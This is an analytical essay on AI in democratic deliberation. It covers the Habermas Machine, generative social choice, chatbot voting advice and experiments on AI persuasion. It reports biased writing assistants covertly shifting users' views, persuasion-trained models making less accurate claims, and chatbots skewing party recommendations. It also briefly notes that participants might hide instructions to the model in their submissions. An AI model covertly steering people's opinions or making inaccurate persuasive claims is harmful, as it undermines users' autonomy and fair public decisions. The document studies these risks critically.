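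In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They say a procedure for settling conflicts must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote meets these requirements if a constitution protects basic rights and permanent minorities. People who lose a vote can ask for a recount. There is no equivalent check when a model turns everybody's opinions into a text, because people who dislike the text can't retrace how the model produced it, and a second run might produce a different one.

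They think language models would be better used in the informal public sphere, meaning the news, conversations and online arguments in which people form opinions and hold the powerful to account. Models could reorder social media feeds to discourage extremism, rewrite official documents in plain language and translate for citizens who struggle with the national language. They could also support forums where people work out what they value, as long as the forums aren't presented as settling disputes.

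Lazar and Manuali think that models could eventually help governments read responses to public consultations, but they don't trust current summaries. When researchers used models to summarise comments on AI policy sent to an American agency, the summaries often changed the meaning in small but significant ways. Models also tend to repeat what many people wrote and miss a rare but important point. In a consultation on the village's bus, that could be the care worker's letter. Common automatic tests may not catch these errors, because they count overlapping words, and dropping a "not" barely changes the count.

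In 2022, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh, in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, urged developers to explore how AI could promote human understanding and deliberation. They were criticising work such as Koster's vote-winning "Democratic AI". They argue that deliberation differs from this approach because people may change their preferences while they talk. They also cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that people can't and shouldn't reconcile every political conflict. A tool that helped people understand one another could still be open to Mouffe's objection if it pressed them to agree about everything.

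Lazar and Manuali admit that no clear line separates the informal sphere from the formal one. A statement that residents agree on in an online forum is informal until the council copies it into its transport plan, so it matters how the forum produced the statement.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known tool for this purpose and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants don't talk to one another. The system deals with each of them privately, like a mediator who shuttles between rooms:

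1. Each member of a group, usually of five, spends about five minutes writing an opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts a batch of possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the winner of the batch.
5. The members rank the winners of several batches themselves, then write criticisms of the one that comes top.
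6. The system drafts new statements in the light of the criticisms. The members rank these and choose between the best old statement and the best new one.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), each batch contained 16 drafts, and the members ranked the winners of four batches. The voting rule stops nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote, so the trick with the copy of plan A would fail. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed.

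The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator, with a generous bonus for every statement that the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The lead was modest and the competition weak, since the mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and they had no round of criticism to help them improve their text. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions.

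Groups also moved closer together, with their agreement scores rising by about eight points on average. If four members of a group agree with a proposal and one disagrees, the group's score is 80 − 20, or 60 points. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Among 372 people who only read one another's opinions, the score didn't change. But human mediators seemed to bring groups together in much the same way when their statements beat the machine's, so the effect may come from this style of mediation rather than from AI.

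The researchers also measured how much each statement leaned towards the minority. On average, 29 per cent of a group held the minority view, and the first statements gave that view a weight of 29 per cent. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36 per cent, a figure no participant chose. Some people would call the increase a proper protection for dissenters, while a member of the majority might ask why complaining should give anyone more weight.

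Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 as a representative sample, but only the 200 recruited with the Sortition Foundation, which has experience running citizens' assemblies, were representative. These 200 took part in three one-hour online sessions in 2023. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the shifts.

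Real assemblies usually hear expert testimony, but this virtual one did not. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that the evening bus runs empty, the system may turn their mistake into a well-written statement.

The assembly largely reproduced the results of the earlier experiments. A replication by independent researchers would be stronger evidence, but none seems to have appeared.

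### Several statements in place of one

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (*Generative Social Choice*, 2023) use a language model to write a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the group. The statements may contradict one another. They want to avoid a limit of ordinary votes, which offer only options somebody specified beforehand. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, Britons could vote to remain or leave, but not for an arrangement in between, even if it might have had more support.

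Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, with each statement standing for 20 of them. The model reads all the opinions and tries to write a statement that the 20th most enthusiastic person would rate as highly as possible. It then predicts everyone's rating of that statement, and the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings leave the pool. The model repeats this with the remaining people until it has five statements. If it tried to maximise the rating of the least enthusiastic of all 100 people instead, it would produce a lowest common denominator.

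Fish and colleagues proved that this procedure never leaves a large enough group with a shared view entirely unrepresented. If 20 people would all rate some possible statement at least 6 out of 7, at least one of them will get a statement that she rates 6 or higher. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write about the topic. It is modest, because the other 19 could get statements they rate lower, and it holds only if the model writes and predicts perfectly.

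In a pilot, 100 Americans gave their opinions on abortion policy, and the system reduced them to five statements. The researchers then matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements in equal groups. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". Lazar and Manuali treat the other 16 as people who saw a significant divergence, which seems harsh. Their better point is that people might have endorsed some other list even more.

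Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel, call the original system largely a proof of concept. Their version limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements, and its guarantee weakens gradually as the model makes more errors. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a list with one sentence for each view would make the group look evenly split, so their method gives the larger group nine-tenths of the words. It did better than four simpler methods on drug reviews and on an online discussion about improving a city.

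The city's three equal groups of residents each put a different aim first. A mediator looking for common ground might write a single text saying that the buses should be quick, fair and clean. Everyone could sign that, but the council wouldn't learn from it which plan to fund. A list of three statements wouldn't settle that either, but the council would at least know that it still had to choose.

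### The power of the drafter

Human mediators have long worked by revising a single draft. At Camp David in 1978, American officials wrote a proposal for peace between Egypt and Israel, collected both sides' objections and rewrote it more than twenty times in under two weeks. The Americans had their own interests, but both delegations knew this and could argue with the drafters. Residents who use the Habermas Machine can criticise its text, but they can't ask what the text was meant to achieve.

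The drafter's influence starts with the choice of question. In the Habermas Machine experiments, a language model generated questions from examples and the researchers vetted them, partly to avoid provoking offensive comments. One question was whether to lower the voting age to 16, which leaves little room for someone who would rather discuss why so few young adults vote. Human assemblies rarely choose their own topics either. Ireland's parliament decided that the country's Citizens' Assembly would discuss abortion, for example, but voters could question the politicians who made that decision.

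Participants then choose only among statements that the model happens to write. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues say that the original system had no special mechanism for making the drafts diverse, beyond preventing exact repeats. Suppose a late bus on Thursdays is the compromise that would satisfy the village, and the model would mention it in one draft out of 50. It would then have a 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28 per cent, chance of appearing at least once in a batch of 16 drafts, and about a 73 per cent chance across four batches. A draft that mentioned it would still have to beat the others in its batch, in a ranking based on the model's prediction of how residents would react to an idea they had never discussed.

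A drafting committee can also miss a good compromise, but any member can propose an amendment in her own words. The amateur human mediators' statements won 44 per cent of the time, which suggests that a public tool should let its users propose amendments too. Lazar and Manuali doubt that politics lacks proposals, and think compromises usually fail because interests compete. If they are right, parties and campaigners could supply most of the missing options, as long as the procedure let them put their texts to a vote.

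Lazar and Manuali also suspect that people may approve of generated statements because these are vague enough to obscure disagreement. The outside raters found the machine's texts more informative than the human ones, which counts against this in small groups. But Tessler and colleagues warn that maximising approval in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, then combining the tables' statements in stages that residents could inspect. Even so, an unpopular view held by one person at every table would be lost if each table's statement left it out, even though 100 people shared it.

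*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several critiques from 2025. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas didn't want people to organise discussion around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the optimisation target, the training data and the method of combining opinions all reflect a view of what deliberation should accomplish. The developers can partly answer these critiques, because a system could also report that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. That would fit Mouffe's view better, but someone would have to design the system to look for disagreement.

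People can sincerely endorse a text that they would never have written. After two-thirds of rounds with the Habermas Machine, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view best, and after the other third they chose their own original opinion. They reported no change of view in 60.3 per cent of rounds, so in at least a quarter of rounds a participant's view must have stayed the same while the group statement expressed it better than their own words had. This counts in the machine's favour. Voters also support manifestos that they couldn't have written, and a good human chair can tell people what they were trying to say.

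However, citizens who approve one text might also have approved another. In the main experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. The residents' preferences over the three bus plans form a cycle, so a drafter who moved from B to A to C and back to B would win two-thirds of the vote each time and end up with the original plan. Ratings provide a check, because the average rating can't rise at every step of a cycle, and statements that took account of the criticisms did win more approval than those that ignored them. Still, when opinions form a cycle, whoever decides when to stop revising chooses the result.

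Both of these systems use published rules for combining opinions, and the Habermas Machine also lets people rank the results. Lazar and Manuali's complaint that a model which produces a consensus text applies no explicit rule therefore needs qualifying, though the drafting and the predictions are still opaque. A wrong prediction can remove a draft before anyone sees it, and models may be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions about them so they can correct mistakes.

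### From experiments to public decisions

Governments have so far used AI mainly to sort what people tell them. Polis, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's, has contributed to national policymaking in Taiwan. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it to propose and vote on ideas for the area's future, and a Google tool based on language models helped summarise the results. That year the Scottish Government also tried out a tool that grouped more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures by theme. Drafting a political goal would give AI a much larger role than it had in Kentucky or Scotland.

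Seven conditions would help to keep goal-setting with citizens when a machine does the drafting. The evidence on them is uneven.

| Condition | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Citizens can reject or reword the question | Not tested with the Habermas Machine; the researchers set the questions |
| Citizens can put their own text to the vote | Partly tested; amateur mediators' statements won 44% of comparisons |
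| Citizens hear evidence and experts first | Common in human assemblies, but not tested with the Habermas Machine |
| Predictions are equally accurate for different kinds of people | Partly tested; results held up in a representative sample, but subgroups need separate tests |
| The result shows disagreement as well as agreement | Tested in surveys with lists of statements |
| Citizens vote on the final wording and can refuse it | Partly tested; participants ranked and rated statements, but nothing depended on the outcome |
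| The method works when people have something to lose | Not tested |

Both supporters and critics worry about the last condition. Lazar and Manuali compare the participants in such experiments to a jury, discussing problems that mostly don't affect them directly. They suspect that almost any method of deliberation would look good under those conditions. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people would take part in good faith if the result mattered. In their experiment, criticism increased the minority's weight in the statement. A bus company that noticed this could get its employees to criticize a statement they liked, hoping to move it further in their favor. Lazar and Manuali add that people might hide instructions to the model in what they write.

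People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports a study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The study didn't show participants what such a system produces, and people who have used one seem more satisfied. In a 2023 study that Tessler and colleagues cite, participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. But Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. The Habermas Machine leaves most of this out because its users never meet. Lazar and Manuali think people are more willing to compromise when they meet face to face. A council could test this by letting residents argue in person first and using the machine only to draft what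 they had agreed.

All of this takes time, even when the machine writes quickly. *Habermolt* (2026) describes how to save more time by having AI representatives write and rank statements for their users. This brings back the problem of digital twins that nobody checks. With the Habermas Machine, citizens write the opinions, criticise the draft and rank the results. If AI representatives did all three and the council automatically adopted the winning statement, the city could end up with a transport goal that no resident had read.

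## Whether citizens who use AI choose or follow patterns

In the UNESCO report, Innerarity warns that people who use AI may believe they are deciding while they follow predetermined patterns. The warning applies even when a city follows a sound procedure for setting a transport goal. Residents may read every draft and vote on the final wording, but if they first asked a chatbot what to think about buses, some of the opinions behind the goal would have come from a machine.

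The warning is correct only if AI affects what people choose and they think it doesn't. An experiment that measures only changes of opinion can't confirm both, because people may know that an argument persuaded them. Nor can a survey in which AI users say they feel free, because AI may not have influenced them.

### What "following a pattern" could mean

Suppose a resident asks an AI assistant to help her decide how much weight the city should give travel time, and she settles on 0.6. A critic who says she followed a pattern could mean that her choice was predictable, that the assistant limited or ordered her options, or that the assistant changed her values without her noticing.

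A citizen's choice can be predictable and still be free. If she commutes for two hours a day, her neighbours could have guessed what she would choose. People with firm convictions are often the easiest to predict. The models that Qi and colleagues tested predicted most American votes correctly, but this did not make those voters less free.

Innerarity sets a more demanding standard for freedom, which in his view includes wanting to change one's past self. In the UNESCO report, he writes that leaving decisions to voters doesn't necessarily make them free, even if they feel free, because people often follow ingrained social norms. But by this standard, voters who have never used a computer follow patterns too, so predictability can't be the harm that AI adds.

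An assistant might instead limit her options, for example by offering her weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 without mentioning that the city could protect the evening bus with a constraint rather than a weight. An assistant that changes her values goes further. She might start the conversation caring most about poor districts and finish it believing that she had always cared most about speed.

### Three tests of autonomy

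Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice autonomous, and their tests classify these cases differently. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* suggests a test of endorsement, under which people act freely when they want to be moved by the desire that moves them. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes fails this test, but the predictable commuter passes if she is happy to be someone who cares about speed.

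The resident whose values changed may also pass this test, because she will approve of her new desires if the assistant also altered the values she uses to judge them. John Christman therefore adds a test of history, which asks whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she learned how she came to have it. A resident would probably feel used if she discovered that a bus manufacturer had paid for the assistant to promote speed. She probably wouldn't if the assistant had changed her mind by showing her accurate figures for journeys to the hospital, even if her opinion had changed just as much.

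Few people could trace the origins of all their opinions, and many inherit a party from their parents. Christman's test allows for this, because it depends on whether they would reject an opinion if they knew its history, not on whether they have investigated that history.

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide when to eat and when to scratch his ear but very little else. The man may endorse every choice he makes and still lack autonomy. An adequate range need not include every possible option, so a short list of good bus plans can be enough. An assistant does harm if it leaves out an option that the resident has reason to want and can't easily hear of elsewhere.

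Predictability is harmless on all three tests. Limiting or ordering the options can be harmful, depending on what is missing. An unnoticed change of values is the most worrying because the person affected can't easily detect it, and asking whether she is content won't reveal it.

### Questionnaires that rank the parties

Voting advice applications openly rank people's options. A user says whether she agrees with a series of policy statements, and the program lists the parties by how closely their positions match her answers. More than a quarter of German voters regularly use the best-known one, the Wahl-O-Mat.

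In *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz combined 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. They found an odds ratio of 1.44 for effects on vote choice. At that ratio, an outcome seen in 20 per cent of non-users would occur in about 26 per cent of users. But the results varied widely between studies, many of which compared people who had chosen to use an application with people who hadn't. Undecided voters may be more likely to look for advice and also more likely to change their minds without it.

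Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025), in *Quality Not Quantity*, avoided this problem with an experiment on 6,501 survey respondents in Germany, Italy and France. Before the 2024 European elections, they invited a random half to use an application, and about 40 per cent of those invited took part. The experiment found no significant effect on turnout, political knowledge or how often people changed party, which about 18 per cent did in both groups. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) used the fact that an application called smartvote was introduced at different times in different Swiss cantons. It also found no change in turnout, and no party clearly benefited, though more voters split their ballots between parties.

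Frese and colleagues did find that coming first in a user's list raised a party's chance of getting that user's vote, by 2 to 6 percentage points. They compared parties that only just came first with parties that only just missed. For example, if a user agrees with party A on 70 per cent of the statements and with party B on 71 per cent, B's small lead puts it first if party C scores 60 per cent, but not if C scores 90 per cent.

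They conclude that the applications work as intended, because users become more likely to vote for the party closest to their views. This conclusion is reasonable, and no political camp gained overall in their data. However, two parties on either side of the threshold match the user almost equally well, so the extra votes come from a party's position on the list. Whoever decides how the list is calculated therefore has some power over the vote.

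For example, a user might agree with party X on 80 per cent of economic statements and 40 per cent of environmental ones, and with party Y on 60 and 80 per cent. If the questionnaire has ten statements of each kind, Y wins by 14 matches to 12. If it has fifteen economic statements and five environmental ones, X wins by 14 to 13. The second choice of statements changes the result by giving the economy three times as much weight as the environment, even though the user's opinions are the same and nobody has lied to her.

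She can at least notice this, because she reads every statement. The Wahl-O-Mat also lets users count some statements double, and she can try another application. A good voting advice application does quite well on the tests of history and options.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

A chatbot that recommends a party gives its user much less to inspect. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four well-known chatbots with two established applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56 per cent of cases, and that one chatbot did so in over 80 per cent.

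The chatbots recommended the far-right PVV about 30 per cent of the time and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA about 25 per cent. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) explains that nearly any preference for the right or the left led to one of these two parties. University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) adds that the chatbots almost never suggested some smaller parties, such as the Christian Democratic CDA, even to a voter whose positions matched theirs perfectly. It quotes the privacy watchdog's vice-chair, Monique Verdier, who warned that voters might "unknowingly be steered toward parties that don't align with their views".

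The test examined only what chatbots recommend, not how voters use the recommendations. D66, a liberal party that the chatbots barely mentioned, narrowly won the most votes that month. The chatbots have since changed, so only a new test could show whether the problem remains.

The result still matters for autonomy, because voters often ask for help when they don't know all the parties. If the chatbot leaves out the party that suits a voter best, she may feel that she has chosen freely from the whole field. By Raz's standard she isn't trapped, since the other parties are on her ballot paper, but she can't learn from the ballot which one she would have preferred.

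### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

Writing assistants can influence people who haven't asked for advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant the researchers had configured to argue for one side. 500 independent readers judged that these people's posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and their answers to a survey afterwards did too.

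Several of the same researchers went further in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci et al., Science Advances, March 2026). Dolan (2026) describes the paper's two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions in favour of testing as they typed, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before they started.

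On a five-point scale, people who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote alone. Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the information in them can't explain the whole shift.

About 30 per cent of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to refuse the suggestions. Still, it suggests that rejecting an assistant's suggestions doesn't fully protect people from being influenced by them.

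The other experiment recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the control group didn't. The researchers measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so these experiments don't show whether the change lasts.

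Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how the influence works. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. The assistant, which used a version of GPT-3, typically made a suggestion after the writer had paused for two seconds. Writers, who often hadn't finished forming their own idea, stopped to judge the suggestion instead and then developed what it had raised. Seeing a suggestion about a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text writers had accepted directly.

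An AI assistant can influence what people write even when they reject its suggestions. Suppose a resident writes "The evening bus" and the assistant suggests "is a poor use of public money". She deletes the phrase, then argues for the rest of her letter that the bus is cheap, when she might otherwise have written about the care worker who depends on it. The suggestion has changed the subject of her letter without changing her opinion of the bus, and a council that reads many such letters may conclude that residents care mainly about cost.

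### Arguments in a conversation

Chatbots that argue openly for one side can also change political opinions. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (December 2025), Lin and colleagues reported that before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

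Another study from that month, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27 per cent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Neither result shows whether a skilled human could have done as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted to an AI about something non-political.

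| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 humans in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

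The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

Chatbots can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing a real petition, in experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

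Most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change a voter's values permanently. But the effect of a conversation on the eve of a referendum has to last only until the next day to influence the vote, and people who talk to a chatbot every week may hear its arguments again before they forget them.

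An exploratory reading of the conversations in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, suggests that moderates are easier to convince and that people with extreme views may become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. But many opponents can be persuaded. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI.

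Whether such persuasion harms autonomy depends heavily on whether the claims are true. A resident who changes her mind after 37 accurate facts about buses has little to regret when she learns how it happened. But participants in these experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. Someone who would have rejected the argument if she had known it was partly false fails Christman's test, even though she followed every step and agreed.

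### Defending an answer one never gave

Even without AI, the feeling of having chosen an opinion is a poor guide to where it came from. In one form of this, which psychologists call choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another, and then give reasons for the choice they didn't make.

*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013) reports an experiment by Lars Hall and colleagues during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. The researchers asked voters about issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, then secretly altered some answers to place each voter in the opposite camp. The voters noticed no more than 22 per cent of the changes when asked to explain these answers. Ninety-two per cent of the voters accepted the altered summary of their views, and 48 per cent were then willing to consider switching coalition.

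In a 2018 study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, participants who had received altered answers still showed a shift in their political attitudes a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give arguments for the altered answers, apparently because defending a view helped them adopt it.

These experiments are a problem for the test of endorsement, because people sincerely endorsed positions they had rejected minutes earlier. They also make the loss look smaller in some cases, because someone whose answer on petrol tax can be reversed without her noticing may not have had a settled view to lose. An assistant that nudged her would then be helping to form an opinion rather than replacing one. But political goals often concern questions on which most people have no settled view, so whoever helps to form one has considerable power.

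### Influence without the feeling of influence

Most persuasion experiments measure how far people's opinions move, but not whether people feel that they changed their opinions themselves. The studies of writing assistants come closest to testing Innerarity's claim because they examined both.

Most participants in the 2023 experiment didn't notice that the assistant was biased or that it was influencing them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, explained in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that writing with an assistant doesn't feel like persuasion, because people think they are expressing their own thoughts with some help. In later experiments, roughly three-quarters of participants with the biased assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied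 that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

Bhat and colleagues interviewed writers and asked more directly about the experience. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the final text, but they overlooked how the suggestions had changed what they were thinking about before they had anything to edit.

These three studies are evidence that people can follow an AI assistant's suggestions while feeling that they are in charge, but three is a small number. Naaman, Jakesch and Bhat helped write all of them, so a replication by another group would be valuable. The researchers made the assistants argue for one side so that the effect would be easier to see, and the models were old. Denying influence also isn't quite the same as feeling free, and only the 19 interviews explored that feeling in any depth. None of the studies asked people to vote on a binding goal.

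People sometimes know that a machine has changed their answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. They almost certainly noticed the influence, because they had just given a different answer.

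Warning people about AI influence has had mixed results. In the study Dolan describes, telling people about the assistant's bias, either before or straight after they wrote, did not change how far their opinions shifted. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning did help people who then talked to a persuasive chatbot. They were told that someone can instruct such a system to persuade and that it may present evidence selectively. The results might differ because a reader can discount a claim that plainly comes from a chatbot, whereas a suggestion she accepts while writing becomes part of her own sentence, but the studies also used different warnings and topics.

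People who were warned after writing that the assistant was biased still kept their new opinions. I doubt that this passes Christman's test for autonomy. Most participants didn't believe that the bias had affected them, so they couldn't accept or reject its part in how they had formed their opinions.

### Parties, newspapers and friends

People have always formed their political opinions under outside influence. They grow up with their parents' loyalties, read newspapers whose owners have interests, and hear about the bus service from a neighbour who uses it. If outside influence destroyed autonomy, no election would ever have been free. In the UOC interview, the political scientist Ana Sofía Cardenal put this objection to Innerarity and asked whether the fully autonomous citizen was just a useful fiction.

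He replied that people were suffering from "digital hysteria", with inflated expectations of technology on one side and panic out of proportion to reality on the other. He described his latest book as a sedative. ECLAC (2024), the UN's economic commission for Latin America, reports that in a lecture in Santiago two years earlier he asked whether new technologies would ruin democracy, and answered that he didn't think so and that "this is going to end well". So his line about predetermined patterns shouldn't be read as a prediction that voters are losing the ability to choose for themselves. But in his reply to Cardenal he didn't say how much influence is compatible with autonomy.

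A good AI adviser can increase citizens' freedom to choose. A resident who doesn't know what an evening bus costs, or that the council has a legal duty to consult her, has fewer real options than one who does. An assistant can explain a 200-page transport plan at any hour, in her first language, without making her feel stupid. It can also show her the best case against her view. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research suggesting that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, because they consider it less biased and less intent on persuading them. There is preliminary evidence that such conversations reduce hostility towards political opponents.

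That trust is helpful if the chatbot deserves it. The same paper warns that users who think a chatbot is neutral can absorb its political bias without noticing. By contrast, a reader of a socialist newspaper knows its politics and can allow for them.

### What an assistant adds

If ordinary influence is acceptable, an objection to AI has to rest on some difference between an assistant and a newspaper or a friend. Scale is an obvious candidate. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI doesn't tire, costs less per conversation than a person and can produce many replies before choosing the most persuasive. A party with 200 volunteers can hold only so many long conversations before polling day. Software removes that limit, but voters still have to be willing to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, whose conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few voters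 would give a party's chatbot that much time, though they are more likely to give it to an assistant they already use for other things.

People seem to fear personal tailoring most, but the evidence that it persuades is weaker. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that adapting arguments to the individual added much less persuasive power than training and instructions did. A system with years of information about someone might do better than one with a few facts, but the experiment gives no reason to assume that today's chatbots persuade voters by exploiting their individual weaknesses.

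I think the biggest difference is that one company can advise millions of people at once. Suppose 10,000 undecided voters each take advice from a friend, and each friend has a 4 per cent chance of changing the voter's mind. If half the friends lean left and half lean right, about 200 votes move in each direction and cancel out. If all 10,000 instead consult one equally persuasive assistant that leans left, about 400 votes move left and none move right to offset them.

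A dominant newspaper or television channel can do this too, which is why many countries limit media ownership. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* argues for a variety of chatbots for a similar reason. Having several suppliers would help only if their models made different mistakes. The four chatbots in the Dutch test all tended to recommend the same two parties.

The supplier's aims may also be hidden. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if both sides of a campaign had equal access to the best models, the companies behind them could tilt the contest by deciding which positions their models would argue for. If a newspaper refuses to print one side's case, the omission is visible and its rivals will point it out, but no rival is there to notice when an assistant gives a slightly weaker argument for one side in a private conversation. Researchers can find such a tilt by testing models systematically,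 as the Dutch authority did, but an individual user can't, because she sees only the answers she receives.

### A free vote with an assistant's weights

These differences matter for political goals because a small change in weights can reverse a decision. In the bus example, the money goes to plan A instead of plan C once the weight on travel time passes about 0.41. Suppose the council asks every resident to name a weight and adopts the average, which would be 0.40 if nobody used AI. Suppose also that 30 per cent of residents consult the same assistant, and its answers discuss journey times a little more than anything else. If this raises the weight those residents choose by 0.05 on average, the overall average rises to 0.415 and the money goes to plan A.

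As a share of the scale's length, the shift in this example is less than half the shift in the writing experiments. Every resident voted secretly, nobody threatened or lied to them, and each could have named any number. The election was free by every formal standard, but the assistant's emphasis decided the result. Its developer may not have intended this or even known that the city was voting.

The council could also misread what residents tell it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studied 2,939 people who wrote paragraphs about political issues with and without help from AI, and found that the help distorted how readers perceived the writers and their opinions. A letter in favour of the evening bus might therefore mislead the council about how strongly its author feels, even if the assistant did not change her opinion.

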